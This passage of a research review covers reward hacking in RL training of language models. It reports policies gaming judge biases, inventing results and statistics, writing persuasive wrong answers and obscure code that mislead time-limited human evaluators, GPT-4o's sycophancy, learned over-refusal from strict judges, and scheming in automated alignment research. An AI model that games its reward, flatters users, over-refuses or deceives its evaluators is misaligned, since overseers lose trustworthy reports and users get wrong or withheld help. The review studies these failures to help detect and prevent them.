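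Exploitation happened only on hard problems, possibly because of how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose the judge gives 1 point to each response it accepts and 0 to the others. If it accepts two of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response has an advantage of +1.73. If it accepts five, the advantage is only +0.77. A worthless response that the judge accepts therefore has a much greater effect on training when honest attempts usually fail.

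The experiments used mathematics problems with planted flaws and a single small policy, so nobody knows whether the prediction carries over to research quality. Some exploitable features may be far more common in research even without planting, since the starting model in the study by Tong and colleagues already wrote invented results into its abstracts. But calculating exposure requires counting how often the judge accepts bad work. A program can do this for mathematics problems, while for research ideas someone would first have to establish which ones are bad.

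### Biases planted in a judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the flaws in the judge instead. Their test environment, CHERRL, pays the policy

reward = score from an ordinary rubric judge + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 if not. The features are certain words, well-wishing phrases, a particular layout, and praise of the response itself. A response can contain these features and still be a real attempt at the task, so they are closer to what a biased judge of research or fiction would reward than the worthless responses in the mathematics experiment were. The environment records the two parts of the reward separately, so researchers can see when the policy begins to optimize for the bonus.

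Researchers trained a Qwen3 policy with 4 billion parameters either to follow instructions or to answer health questions, with a bonus for one feature at a time. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and feature, but the starting point varied widely.

| Task | Feature | Exploitation begins at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Well-wishing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
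| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature is in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in good ones. For example, if half of the good responses have the feature (odds of 1) and a third of the bad ones do (odds of 0.5), the ratio is 2. The model took longer to adopt features that were more common in bad responses, probably because training towards good responses also suppressed them. This pattern is tentative because there are only six cases, but it stayed the same when the team made the bonus larger or smaller.

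If the pattern holds for research proposals, policies will first pick up biases toward features that good proposals contain, such as technical detail. These biases are also the hardest to notice, because the early increase in those features looks like improvement.

Exploitation spread faster when the feature was easier for the policy to produce. When asked to, the policy produced the required layout 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. Once exploitation had begun, the layout spread much more slowly than the other features.

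On HealthBench, which tests the task itself, ordinary training raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Arena-Hard, a general test in which another language model compares pairs of answers, was less reliable for detecting such damage. The policy trained on instruction tasks with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the starting model and 8.5 for the policy trained without the bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the evaluator favoured some of the same features that the policy had learned to exploit.

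They also built an agent that reads the training logs and looks for the step at which exploitation began. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. Its best version's estimates were off by 20 steps on average across the six runs. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed exploitation in three of the six. A response full of well-wishing can look natural by itself, and the change becomes obvious only when late responses are compared with early ones. The agent's task was easier than it would be in practice, because each run had only one planted bias.

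### More than one judge

Averaging the scores of several reward models should make the reward harder to exploit if the models make different mistakes. If one of five models gives an irrelevant answer 3 points and the other four give it −1, the average is −0.2 and the median is −1, so the answer earns no reward. But errors that all five models share remain, as shared errors do in a majority vote among human raters.

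Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested such ensembles at Google. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random starting values and the sample of text they were trained on. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary responses, but their scores differed on responses from an optimised policy. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of the same 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time.

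The team then used the reward models to select the best of many summaries. A larger reward model compared the selected summaries with ordinary outputs from the starting model and preferred the selected ones this often:

| Reward used for selection | Preferred |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five that differed only in fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Five that differed in pretraining | 90.0% |

The evaluator was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may have overrated all three. Ensembles also did better under an evaluator without that training, but its scores showed more over-optimisation in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

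Models still exploited even the most varied ensemble in some ways. About 8% of the assistant's responses in the human preference data contained lists, compared with about 50% after training. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Otherwise, summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. People had only slightly preferred longer summaries in the training data, but every reward model learned that preference and extended it to summaries far longer than any it had seen. Because the scores agreed, the ensemble gave no sign of uncertainty.

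Ensembles of prompted language models have failed in a similar way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator. But after enough training, the group's reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show how a shared error can spread. They trained policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters either to answer short factual questions or to say "I don't know", with judge models deciding which answers to accept. They made the judges strict so that the policies would learn not to guess. One policy knew the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia. Its training questions included only 12 such capitals that it answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the policy declined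 to answer 98% of the 187, none of which had appeared in training. When they blocked the words "I don't know", the policy got 94% of the refused capitals right.

Adding judges from different developers did not help. On one set of questions, when one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the policies trained on it refused 85% and 95% of questions about such capitals. Overall accuracy and the share of refused questions did not reveal the problem. If every judge on a panel undervalued replication studies, a policy might similarly learn to stop proposing them, although these experiments covered only factual questions.

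## Learning from a few experts' own feedback

Human experts are the obvious remedy when every model on a panel shares a blind spot, but reinforcement learning needs verdicts far faster than people can give them. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model that writes 384 research ideas per update, so an expert's ratings of 2,000 ideas would last about five updates. They therefore collected all their ratings before training began, then used a reward model in place of the expert. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Christine Ye and Joe Benton went back to the expert repeatedly during training and asked for written criticism as well as scores.

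### A reward model for each rater

Gu and colleagues took 400 requests for research ideas that people had submitted to the Hypogenic AI platform and had five language models each propose one idea per request. Two PhD researchers both rated how much they liked each of the 2,000 ideas, on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. Reviewers in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues took 32 minutes per proposal. At that rate, each researcher would have needed more than 1,000 hours, so they presumably judged the ideas much more quickly. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored every idea out of 100 on seven scales, such as novelty and feasibility.

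Each of the five raters had a separate reward model with 27 billion parameters and a separate policy with 8 billion. Each reward model learns mainly how its rater ranks the five ideas for one request, by dividing 100% among them so that each extra point on the PhD researchers' scale multiplies an idea's share by 7.4. Unlike a pairwise preference, these shares show how much better one idea is than another.

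The policy's reward combines the rater's taste with a set of deductions:

reward = taste score − five quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty

One judge model, shared by all five raters, marks each idea from 0 to 4 on each of faithfulness, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. Each mark becomes a penalty of (4 − mark)/4. A badly formatted answer loses 2 points. The length penalty is zero up to 2,000 characters and rises steadily to 2 points at 4,000. Here are two invented ideas; the second reports results from an experiment that nobody has run.

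| | Idea A | Idea B |
|---|---|---|
| Taste score | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Marks for the five qualities | 4, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 2, 3, 3 |
| Quality penalties | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| Length penalty | 0 (1,900 characters) | 0.50 (2,500 characters) |
| Reward | 0.45 | −0.90 |

The rater would like B more, but the policy learns to prefer A. The faithfulness penalty is meant to discourage invented results like those that the policies trained on citations wrote into their abstracts.

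The penalties are the same size for every rater, but the taste scores are on different scales. A model's taste score runs from about 0 to 7, while a PhD researcher's runs from −2 to 2. The quality marks can change the reward by up to 5 points, which is more than the whole range of a PhD researcher's ratings. The policies trained for the two researchers may therefore reflect the shared judge more, and personal taste less, than the policies trained for the models.

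### Taking out the sales pitch

Before the reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in plain, restrained language. The rewriter removes words such as "revolutionary" and "paradigm-shifting" and any certainty the text does not support. It has instructions not to change the scientific content. The reward model scores the rewritten version, while the quality judge and the length check use the original. The policy should therefore gain nothing from persuasive wording.

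Neutral rewriting can only remove the advantage a policy gains from wording. If a policy earns reward by adding technical components, as many of the policies in earlier experiments did, those components are part of the content and the rewriter has to keep them. The rewriter could also tidy up a muddled idea, so that the policy earns reward for clarity the rewriter added. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that someone still needs to check how well the rewriting preserves content.

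In one printed example, the policy was asked for ideas about building practice environments in which language models learn to use tools. Before training, it proposed a framework for generating environments that change over time. After training on Haiku's taste, it proposed a controlled comparison between environments with explicit rules for each change and environments in which a language model improvises the changes. The predicted taste score rose from 3.27 to 4.64. The new idea is a sharper question and is easier to test. Its description also names ten existing systems and benchmarks, whereas the earlier one named none. The added names may reflect better grounding in the literature, or they may be a habit that raises the reward model's score, and neutral rewriting keeps them in either case.

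### How personal the learned taste was

Gu and colleagues tested whether the reward models had learned individual preferences by having each model predict every rater's choices on 80 requests held back from reward-model training. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked in the same order as each PhD researcher, excluding pairs the researcher had rated equally. Guessing would score 50%.

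| Ratings to predict | Trained on Terra | Trained on Gemini | Trained on Haiku | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 67.1 | 60.5 | 54.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| PhD 2 | 62.0 | 53.0 | 45.8 | 74.6 | 80.0 |

The reward models trained on model ratings predicted the two people's preferences poorly. For PhD 2, two of the three were close to guessing. There is no reason to expect that a policy trained to score well with Haiku would have produced ideas this researcher liked. Some of the gap may come from the set-up, because the models added up marks on seven scales while the people simply said how much they liked an idea. The reward models trained on model ratings also received a literature review that the other two did not. Even so, these results are a reason to distrust comparisons of research ideas that rely only on model ratings.

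The evidence that the two researchers differ from each other is much weaker. The reward model trained on PhD 2's feedback predicted PhD 1's choices only 1.9 points less accurately than PhD 1's own reward model did, though the gap was 5.4 points in the other direction. Gu and colleagues used the same 80 requests to choose which version of each reward model to keep, which slightly favours a rater's own model. Both researchers had taken part in a pilot within the team's lab, so their tastes may be more similar than those of two researchers picked at random. The reward models seem to have learned mostly a taste that the two researchers share and the three models lack.

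A reward model for one person might still be easier to train than one for everybody. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that reward models trained on people's ratings of personalised answers correlated with those ratings at only about 0.3. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that corresponds to ordering about 60% of pairs correctly. The raters agreed only moderately with one another, which limits how well any reward model can predict a general verdict. These reward models were also far smaller than the ones in *TIGER*, so comparing the two sets of figures does not show how much the personal approach helped.

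### What taste added to the ideas

Gu and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and compared the resulting policies with the full system's policy on 76 new requests. Terra, whose taste the policies had been trained to match, was the only judge.

| Compared with | Full system won, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| Policy trained without the quality judge | 69 |
| Policy trained without the taste score | 51 |
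| Policy trained without neutral rewriting | 45 |
| Untrained model | 60 |
| Best of eight ideas from the untrained model, by taste score | 60 |

The quality judge mattered most. Without it, a policy trained mainly to match Terra's taste produced ideas that Terra rejected more than nine times out of ten. This looks like over-optimisation, which would be unsurprising because training used a fixed reward model and no KL penalty. The taste score also helped, since 51 wins out of 76 is well beyond chance. The result for neutral rewriting is less certain, because two equally good policies would produce a margin at least as wide as 45 to 31 about one time in seven.

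The last two rows suggest that the taste score was a weak guide by itself. Choosing the best of eight ideas by taste score did no better against the full system than taking a single idea from the untrained model. The full system's advantage came from training on taste and quality together.

The two PhD researchers compared ideas from their own policies with ideas from GPT-4.1, a model released in 2025. PhD 1 chose the trained policy's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and PhD 2 in 17 of 30. If a researcher had no preference and tossed a coin for each pair, the chance of the trained policy winning at least 19 would be 10.0%, and the chance of it winning at least 17 would be 29.2%. Counting equally lopsided results in GPT-4.1's favour as well doubles these figures to 20% and 58%.

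Either result could be due to chance, and so could the two combined. If the researchers had no real preference, the trained policy would still win at least 36 of 60 comparisons 8% of the time, and a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur 16% of the time. PhD 1's true rate of preferring the trained policy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 78%, and PhD 2's from 39% to 73%. A researcher would have had to choose the trained policy in at least 21 of 30 pairs to meet the usual 5% standard. If the true rate were 60%, a study would need about 200 pairs to have a good chance of detecting the preference.

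A larger test against GPT-4.1 would still not show that personal taste made the difference, because the trained policy might simply write better ideas for anyone. Testing for personal taste requires a comparison with a policy trained for somebody else. Gu and colleagues made that comparison only with the three models as judges. On 30 requests, each judge compared ideas from its own policy with ideas from each of the other two, and the other policies won only 52 of 180 comparisons, so personal training worked for the models. For the two people, nobody has yet tested whether PhD 1 prefers the policy trained for PhD 1 to the one trained for PhD 2.

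### Stopping to ask again

Ye and Benton also had a reward model score most of the outputs, but they kept updating it. The procedure is a loop:

1. The current policy writes new responses, and the expert criticises and scores some of them.
2. The researchers use this feedback to update the judge model that supplies the reward.
3. The policy trains against the updated judge.
4. The expert scores a small new sample. If the average has clearly fallen, the loop returns to step 1. Otherwise training continues.

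The experiment used a stronger model in place of a human expert. Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert on 1,000-word short stories by Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert on plans of about 1,000 words by Claude Haiku 4.5, each describing the best first experiment for an AI alignment project. The judge that supplied the reward started as a copy of the policy. This arrangement imitates a future in which people supervise models cheaply and quickly through weaker judges, although model experts, unlike people, do not get tired. The experiment does not address whether experts can judge alignment research at all.

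Stopping when the expert's score falls is sensible if the score rises to one peak and then declines. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved something close to this for best-of-n selection and similar methods. Under certain mathematical conditions, as selection becomes stronger, true quality either only rises, only falls, or changes direction exactly once. That change can also be from falling to rising, and stopping at the first decline would then be a mistake. The proof covers choosing among finished responses, not training a policy. In training, Ye and Benton saw the point of decline vary a good deal between runs.

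They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

gap recovered = (score with the method − starting score) / (score with the expert judging everything − starting score)

Training directly on the expert's scores raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 points for plans, but it took on the order of 100,000 expert scores. A method that raises the average for stories by 13 points therefore recovers a third of the gain from direct training. The next table shows how much of that gain each method recovered, and how many times fewer expert judgements it needed than direct training.

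| Method | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 8% | 39% |
| Weak judge with a rubric based on the expert's feedback | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Weak judge fine-tuned on less written feedback | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Weak judge fine-tuned on more written feedback | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100%, smaller saving |

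Even the weak judge alone benefited from the expert's scores, which the researchers used to decide when to stop. For stories, giving this judge a rubric recovered about four times as much of the gap as using the judge alone. For experiment plans, the rubric brought no improvement, perhaps because Haiku 4.5 was already a fairly good judge. Later revisions of the rubric added little in either task.

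When the judges were taught by rubric, most of the expert's work went into testing them. Each rubric came from only ten examples of the expert's grading, but the researchers needed expert scores for 800 responses to choose the best three of 20 rubrics for stories, and for another 100 responses each time they checked for over-optimisation.

Fine-tuning changes the judge's parameters, so the judge can learn from thousands of examples. The judges trained this way withstood optimisation better, and the researchers could update them on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for a decline. Fine-tuning still requires a lot of human work. The lighter version for experiment plans began with 3,000 written critiques. Goel and colleagues allowed their experts 45 minutes per judgement, and at that rate the critiques alone would take 2,250 hours.

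Ye and Benton tried to save effort by asking the expert about the responses likely to be most informative, such as those on which the weak judge's repeated scores varied most. This worked no better than choosing at random, but they tested it only for judges guided by prompts, which can take in only five to ten examples at a time. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind had more success with pairwise preferences in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, and used an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which two responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their policy matched one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. A large reward model supplied those comparisons too, so the saving with real people is unknown.

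### Reasons and scores

Ye and Benton tested how much the written criticism mattered by training a reward model for stories on the expert's scores alone. It received as many graded stories as the largest fine-tuned judge, starting with 20,000. In every round, the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps. New scores restored its agreement with the expert each time, but the agreement soon collapsed again. The judge trained on full critiques lasted 800 steps between updates and recovered the whole gap.

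In another version, the researchers taught the judge using only the expert's written criticism, without the scores. This judge recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as a judge given both.

One explanation is that a score doesn't show why the expert gave it. If a story gets 40 out of 100, the fault might be the plot, the style or the length, so a reward model can fit that score in many ways, some of which a policy can exploit. A critique that identifies a sentimental ending as the fault rules out most of them. But the score-only reward model also produced its number immediately, while the other judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring, so their advantage may come partly from that reasoning and not only from the richer feedback.

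Among the story judges that Raychev and colleagues trained, those that gave no reasons did better, but the judges that gave reasons had learned only from verdicts, with no expert critiques to imitate. The choice of evaluator could also explain the difference, because in both studies the judges that did better were more like the evaluator in whether they gave reasons.

Two projects have used criticism written by people. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model judging which of two responses is better can be right half the time by guessing, so training that rewards only the verdict also reinforces bad reasons that happen to lead to the right choice. They rewarded models for writing critiques similar to human ones, which improved accuracy.

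Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, made the comparison with human criticism more specific. From a human critique, a model extracts the points that a good critique should make. A second model then checks whether the judge's critique makes each point correctly, leaves it out or gets it wrong, and a formula turns the counts into a score:

critique score = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + missing + 2 × wrong)

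A critique that makes three points correctly, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. A wrong point lowers the score more than a missing one, which discourages padding a critique with guesses. The judge earns this score only when its verdict is also right. People wrote critiques for 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs, and a model trained on those critiques predicted the important points for the rest. The resulting judges beat those trained on verdicts alone across seven tests, including *LitBench*. This is better evidence that human reasons are worth collecting than a model expert can provide, but it covers only the judges' accuracy, not the policies they would be used to train.

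### When following the judge helps the expert

Ye and Benton also worked out when training against a weak judge should raise the expert's score. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y. The expert's average score is the sum, over all responses, of π(y) times the expert's score for y. In this derivation, an advantage is a response's score minus the average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. A small training step changes each probability by roughly

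change in π(y) = η × π(y) × judge's advantage for y

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying each change by the expert's score and adding up gives

change in expert's average = η × average of (judge's advantage × expert's score)

The judge's advantages average zero, so we can subtract the expert's average from every one of the expert's scores without changing the result. That leaves

change in expert's average = η × average of (judge's advantage × expert's advantage) = η × ρ × σ(judge) × σ(expert)

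Here ρ is the correlation between the two sets of advantages, and each σ is a standard deviation. If ρ is positive, a small enough step raises the expert's score, even when the judge is often wrong.

Suppose the policy gives four responses equally often, and η is 0.1.

| Response | Expert's score | Expert's advantage | Judge's score | Judge's advantage | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
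| A | 80 | +20 | 7 | +1 | 27.5% |
| B | 60 | 0 | 8 | +2 | 30.0% |
| C | 50 | −10 | 5 | −1 | 22.5% |
| D | 50 | −10 | 4 | −2 | 20.0% |

The judge wrongly ranks B first, yet the expert's average rises from 60 to 61.25. This gain of 1.25 equals 0.1 times 12.5, the average product of the advantages. The correlation is 0.65.

The formula also contains the spread of the judge's scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives the starting policy's responses nearly equal scores, true quality rises slowly, no matter how accurately the model ranks them. A less accurate reward model that separates the responses more widely can therefore improve the policy faster. GRPO hides this problem by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores.

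Each response contributes to the sum separately. If the judge's advantage for a response has the wrong sign, training makes a bad response more likely or a good one less likely. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change to reverse each sign, and give less weight to responses whose signs would reverse easily. Responses with small advantages and unusual features get the least weight. In tests with a larger reward model standing in for people, this method usually produced better summaries and answers than the alternatives, and it needs no new expert feedback. However, it cannot detect a wrong sign that only a large change would reverse.

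### Why a good correlation does not last

The formula describes one small step from the current policy. Each step changes the mix of responses, and the correlation depends on that mix. To take an invented case, suppose that the responses differ in substance and in padding, independently of each other. The judge likes both, while the expert likes substance and dislikes padding half as strongly:

judge's score = substance + padding

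expert's score = substance − ½ × padding

The average product of their advantages is then the variance of substance minus half the variance of padding. At the start, the responses differ widely in substance (variance 4) and little in padding (variance 1), so the average product is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 and the correlation is 0.76. Training rewards both substance and padding. After a while, nearly every response has about as much substance as the policy can produce, and the responses differ mainly in padding. If the variances are now 0.5 for substance and 4 for padding, the average product is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and the correlation is −0.58. Training on the same judge's scores now lowers the expert's score.

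Ye and Benton saw the correlation fall in this way during training, and it fell faster for judges that were easier to exploit. The correlation helped them choose between judges made by similar methods, but it didn't tell them how long training against a judge would keep raising the expert's score, which sometimes dropped while the correlation was still positive. Their estimates of the expert's gain were usually too high, and were often positive when the score was actually falling. One reason they suggest is that losses can be much more sudden than gains, as when a policy starts to write incoherently or at enormous length. The derivation also treats each response separately, whereas a real update affects even responses that nobody sampled, because all responses depend on the same parameters.

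Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on this breakdown. They call a proxy reward reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the starting policy, and they say reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. In one of their examples, a traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars learn to raise the average speed. With ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. The trained cars blocked the slip roads so that motorway traffic could flow freely, while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely.

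They also proved how much improvement is certain when the correlation at the start is r:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The gains are measured in standard deviations under the starting policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and it grows much faster than KL divergence when the policy favours responses that were very rare at the start. If the correlation r is 0.6, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.8)/0.6, or 0.33. If the policy moves on until the proxy gain is 1.5 and χ² is 4, the bound becomes (1.5 − 1.6)/0.6. This is below zero, so the original correlation no longer guarantees any improvement. In the paper's language-model experiment, training without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and with a χ² penalty to 16.9.

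Neither *TIGER* nor Ye and Benton's story experiments used a penalty of this kind. Ye and Benton relied instead on updating the judge with criticism of the policy's latest work. To see what those updates added, they retrained the story policy from scratch with judges saved from different rounds. All the judges agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained policy's stories, but after several hundred training steps, the judges from later rounds agreed more closely than the earlier ones did. Judges from the second and third rounds recovered the full performance gap, but the judge that had learned only from the untrained policy's stories did not.

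Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also tested repeated updating with a reward model in place of people, and found similar benefits. Over-optimisation decreased over four rounds, especially when each new reward model trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far. The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early damage, so restarting from the original policy each time was safer. This supports Ye and Benton's decision to check often and stop early, because they also found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

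The reward models in *TIGER* reached 76.6% and 80.0% accuracy for the two PhD researchers on ideas written by the original five models. Neither researcher rated any ideas that their own policy wrote in training, so these figures do not measure how well the reward models judged the ideas they were rewarding by the end of training.

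## When people approve of work that is wrong

Fresh feedback keeps a reward model's scores close to people's judgements, but it doesn't help when those judgements are wrong. If a wrong answer looks right to people, training on their approval can teach a policy to write more convincing wrong answers. To measure this effect, researchers need tasks where they know the correct answer but evaluators with little time do not.

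### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used a reading task and a programming task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter policy answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. Groups of three to five people had determined the correct answers without a time limit. In the programming task, another policy of the same size wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed every unit test for the problem, 34 on average.

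Neither policy was rewarded according to this true verdict. For reading, the team tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies. For programming, any program that passed the two easiest tests earned the reward. This rule imitated human checkers, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

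People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which model had written them. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

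| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' errors, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' true accuracy hardly changed. The last row is the evaluators' *false positive rate*, which Wen and colleagues calculated only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up approving more than half of these wrong answers.

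The evaluators used the full three minutes for both models' answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The result also isn't due to a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of the evaluators in each setting made more errors after the model was trained.

Both versions of the reading policy invented evidence, but the trained version's was more plausible. In one answer about open-access journals, it supported the wrong choice with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming policy wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of reading it. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The starting model's program for the same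 problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. Since the training method was the same, this suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

### A policy that could not read the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found another reason for the reading results. During training, the software cut each story off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of its length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models received no story to check its answers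 against. The policy could learn little except how to argue more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Training against the general reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to that level, so most of the improvement came from access to the full story.

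This greatly weakens the reading results as evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it doesn't establish the opposite. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three settings and didn't have people judge the new answers. The corrected policy still gets 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured whether people accept those wrong answers more readily than the starting model's mistakes.

The programming result has held up better, although the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues write in another version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

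In a reply on the same page, Wen and colleagues argue that many developers shorten texts in training, and that busy supervisors don't read long references either. The second point partly applies to research proposals, because nobody who judges a proposal has seen the result of the experiment. But a policy that writes proposals usually has some information about which ideas are better, so it can learn to do more than persuade, which the original reading policy mostly could not.

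Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some further evidence. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48% over the starting model. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading someone with literally true statements). These figures measure misleading language, not how many people believed it.

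### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

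The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. A thumbs-down often identifies a real fault, but users sometimes prefer a reply because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A change of weights can be enough to reverse what a policy learns. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid reply wins by 0.90 to 0.50. If its share falls to 30%, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

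OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent this. The update did well on standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward and was not an independent check. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when user trials look good.

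In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A flattering reply can earn a thumbs-up immediately, while any harm from bad advice comes later and never affects the reward.

This is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer as well as a reward model. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up signal alone, because OpenAI changed several things at once and describes no experiment that separates their effects. OpenAI could correct its mistake within days because wide use exposed it.

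### Research that decides whether a model is safe

Mistakes in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, might not be found so quickly. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a plan to hand more and more of this research to AI agents, with each generation of agents helping to assess the next. The plan ends with an estimate of how likely the new model is to be *scheming*, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves.

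The argument depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, so experts can check the result and agree about it. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even though it is hard to write down a rule for doing so. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge. One may be deciding what a model's good behaviour in a test implies about its behaviour in situations too dangerous to stage.

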